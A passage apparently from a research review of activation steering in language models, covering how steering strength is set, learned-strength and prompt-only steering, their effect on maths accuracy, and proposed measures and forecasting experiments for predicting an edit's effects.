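|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Readability (simpler text) | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 | 5.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Sentiment responds roughly as hoped, but readability doesn't. The text gets simpler at strength 1 and then slightly less simple at strength 2, while the reported spread of the scores roughly doubles, from 2.8 to 5.7. Toxicity doesn't change until strength 2, so someone who had tried only lower strengths would have predicted no effect.

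Quality declined in two stages at high strengths. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, especially for sentiment, and then repeated words associated with the vector. Llama 8B maintained quality at strengths between about −1.5 and 1.5 with the sentiment vector, but its quality dropped sharply above 1 with the toxicity vector. At strength 5, topic scores also fell because the text was no longer coherent. In a Qwen model, steering towards toxicity also made the summaries more negative, while steering sentiment didn't noticeably affect toxicity.

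Instructions hardly affected quality, and on the larger models they controlled the text about as well as steering did. Combining the two allowed much weaker steering. In one Gemma model, steering at strength 0.5 with a matching instruction shifted sentiment about as far as steering alone at strength 1.5.

### Strength has no natural unit

A strength that is safe for one vector may not be safe for another, because the size of the edit also depends on the vector's length, which in Braun's data varies with the behaviour. For example, adding (1, 0) at strength 2 is the same edit as adding (2, 0) at strength 1. Dividing each vector by its length would remove this ambiguity, but edits of the same size could still have different effects. The same edit changes a short activation proportionally more than a long one, and later layers respond more to some directions than to others.

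Researchers therefore usually search for a good strength separately for each vector, which can mean generating hundreds of answers every time. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the strength α together with the direction v instead. The difficulty is that the model sees only their product. If α changes by Δα and v by Δv in one training step, the edit changes by

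$$\Delta(\alpha v) = (\Delta\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v),$$

and one of these terms can easily swamp the others. For an activation vector with n numbers, Bao and colleagues start α at a multiple of √n and the entries of v at around 1/√n. With n = 4,096, that means multiples of 64 and of 1/64, so the entries of the product start at a similar size however wide the model is. The two learning rates follow the same pattern.

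On AxBench's smaller Gemma model, a vector trained at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.072, while one trained on the same objective with a learned strength scored 0.736. An earlier method that trained at many strengths and then searched for the best scored 0.663. The new method is still very sensitive to its starting values and learning rates, but researchers can tune those once for a given layer and model and reuse them for every concept. Training finds a strength that works on the training task, but researchers can't tell from this what would happen at twice that strength or on another task.

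### Steering only the prompt

Bao and colleagues also changed where the vector acts. Most vectors act at every token, including those the model generates, but theirs can act on only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. It then affects later tokens only through their attention to those four. With a training objective like that of RePS, this raised the AxBench score from 0.769 to 0.803 on the small Gemma model, and from 0.982 to 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, where a written prompt scored 1.060. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the written prompt still scored higher, at 1.075 to 0.905.

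Those small differences did not predict how well the steered models did at school mathematics. The table shows the percentage of problems they solved, averaged over 50 concepts.

| Steering towards a concept | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Written prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector at every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

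A model inevitably loses some ability to solve problems when it has to bring an unrelated concept into its working, and the written prompt caused some loss too. But a vector with a respectable AxBench score nearly eliminated that ability. AxBench does measure how well answers follow the instruction, so its score probably didn't reflect this loss because its general instructions required less exact reasoning.

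Applying the vector to fewer tokens limited the damage but weakened the steering on the smaller models. With these mathematics prompts of about a thousand tokens, the four-token vector scored 0.39 for steering on Gemma-2 2B, against 0.70 for the vector applied at every token. On Qwen, the four-token vector scored higher, at 1.08 against 0.90. The vectors applied at every token were also the hardest for users to override, and reducing them to 80% or 50% strength didn't remove the trade-off between resisting users' attempts to override the steering and keeping the model capable.

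### Six measurements of control

Most of these studies measure one or two aspects of an edit's behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, proposes measuring six:

- *reachability*: how close the output comes to a set target at the normal strength
- *signed reversal*: whether the opposite edit moves an example from the target side back again
- *dose response*: whether progress towards the target follows the strength in order
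- *feedback controllability*: whether adjusting the strength while watching the output can bring it to a chosen value
- *off-target preservation*: how little the predictions on unrelated prompts change
- *held-out reuse*: whether the chosen places, or the complete edit, work on new prompts

Zhang tested edits at up to eight places in models of at most 4 billion weights. Some edits used a different direction for each test prompt, computed from the difference between that prompt's activations and those of a matching prompt with the desired output. These did well, but they need a matching prompt, which a user wouldn't normally have. Edits with a fixed direction, averaged over training examples, are closer to ordinary steering vectors, and their effects were much harder to predict.

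In eight repetitions with fixed directions on science and technology questions, progress rose steadily with strength in four and fell steadily in the other four. This happened with all three methods for choosing the places to edit. Someone who saw one of the rising curves and expected the next edit to raise progress too would have been wrong about half the time.

An edit whose effect increased steadily with strength could still fail the other tests. For refusal, progress toward the target increased with strength in all 48 tests, but none of the edits reached its target at normal strength or passed the reversal test. For sentiment, two methods closed about 94% of the average gap on new prompts with fixed edits, but none of their eight repetitions met the target criterion because the errors on individual prompts were large.

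In another set of multiple-choice tests, the places chosen for an edit carried over to new questions better than the strengths did. Reusing the places and refitting the strengths recovered about 99% of the desired change, while reusing the whole edit unchanged recovered about 2%. Refitting uses the new questions' target answers, so the 99% figure does not measure how well an edit's effect can be predicted in advance.

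With feedback, an edit can reach a target without a prediction of its effect, much as a thermostat can hold a temperature without a model of the house. On humanities questions, the best method reached 46 of 48 chosen values when directions were computed for each prompt, but each method reached only 8 with fixed directions, and 6 of the 48 were already within tolerance before any steering. Feedback also corrects only the quantity being measured. The multiple-choice edits shifted predictions on unrelated prompts by at least a hundred times the limit Zhang had set, though the procedure used for them included no penalty for such changes.

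Zhang calls the experiments exploratory. A single author ran them on small models, often with only about a dozen test examples per repetition, and the pass marks are adjustable. The six measurements are probably more useful than the particular pass rates, because they separate claims that papers on steering often conflate.

### Whether people can make the forecast

None of these studies tests whether a person who understands an edit can predict its effects. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk et al., 2026) reports a human evaluation of steering, but the participants judged texts they had read rather than predicting them. A limited search found no study that compares people's forecasts for small edits, large edits and prompts. This is a serious gap, because such a comparison would be the most direct test of the claim that small edits are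 easier to understand.

The experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. Some forecasters would study an edit and whatever explanation comes with it, while others would see only its test scores. Both groups would then give the probability that each new input will move in the intended direction. One way to score them is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the input moved as intended and 0 otherwise. In the example with seven rises and three falls, someone who knows only the overall rate would say 70% every time and get an average error of

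$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times (0 - 0.7)^2 = 0.21.$$

Someone who knew exactly which inputs would produce a fall would score 0, and someone who was always certain of a rise would score 0.30. If people who had studied the edit also scored about 0.21, studying it would not have helped them predict its effect on individual inputs.

A fair comparison would need edits of different sizes with similar effects on the target. Otherwise a tiny edit could look predictable just because it did little. The forecasts would also have to cover unrelated tasks, because an edit's main effect can be easy to predict, as with the model retrained to write in lowercase.
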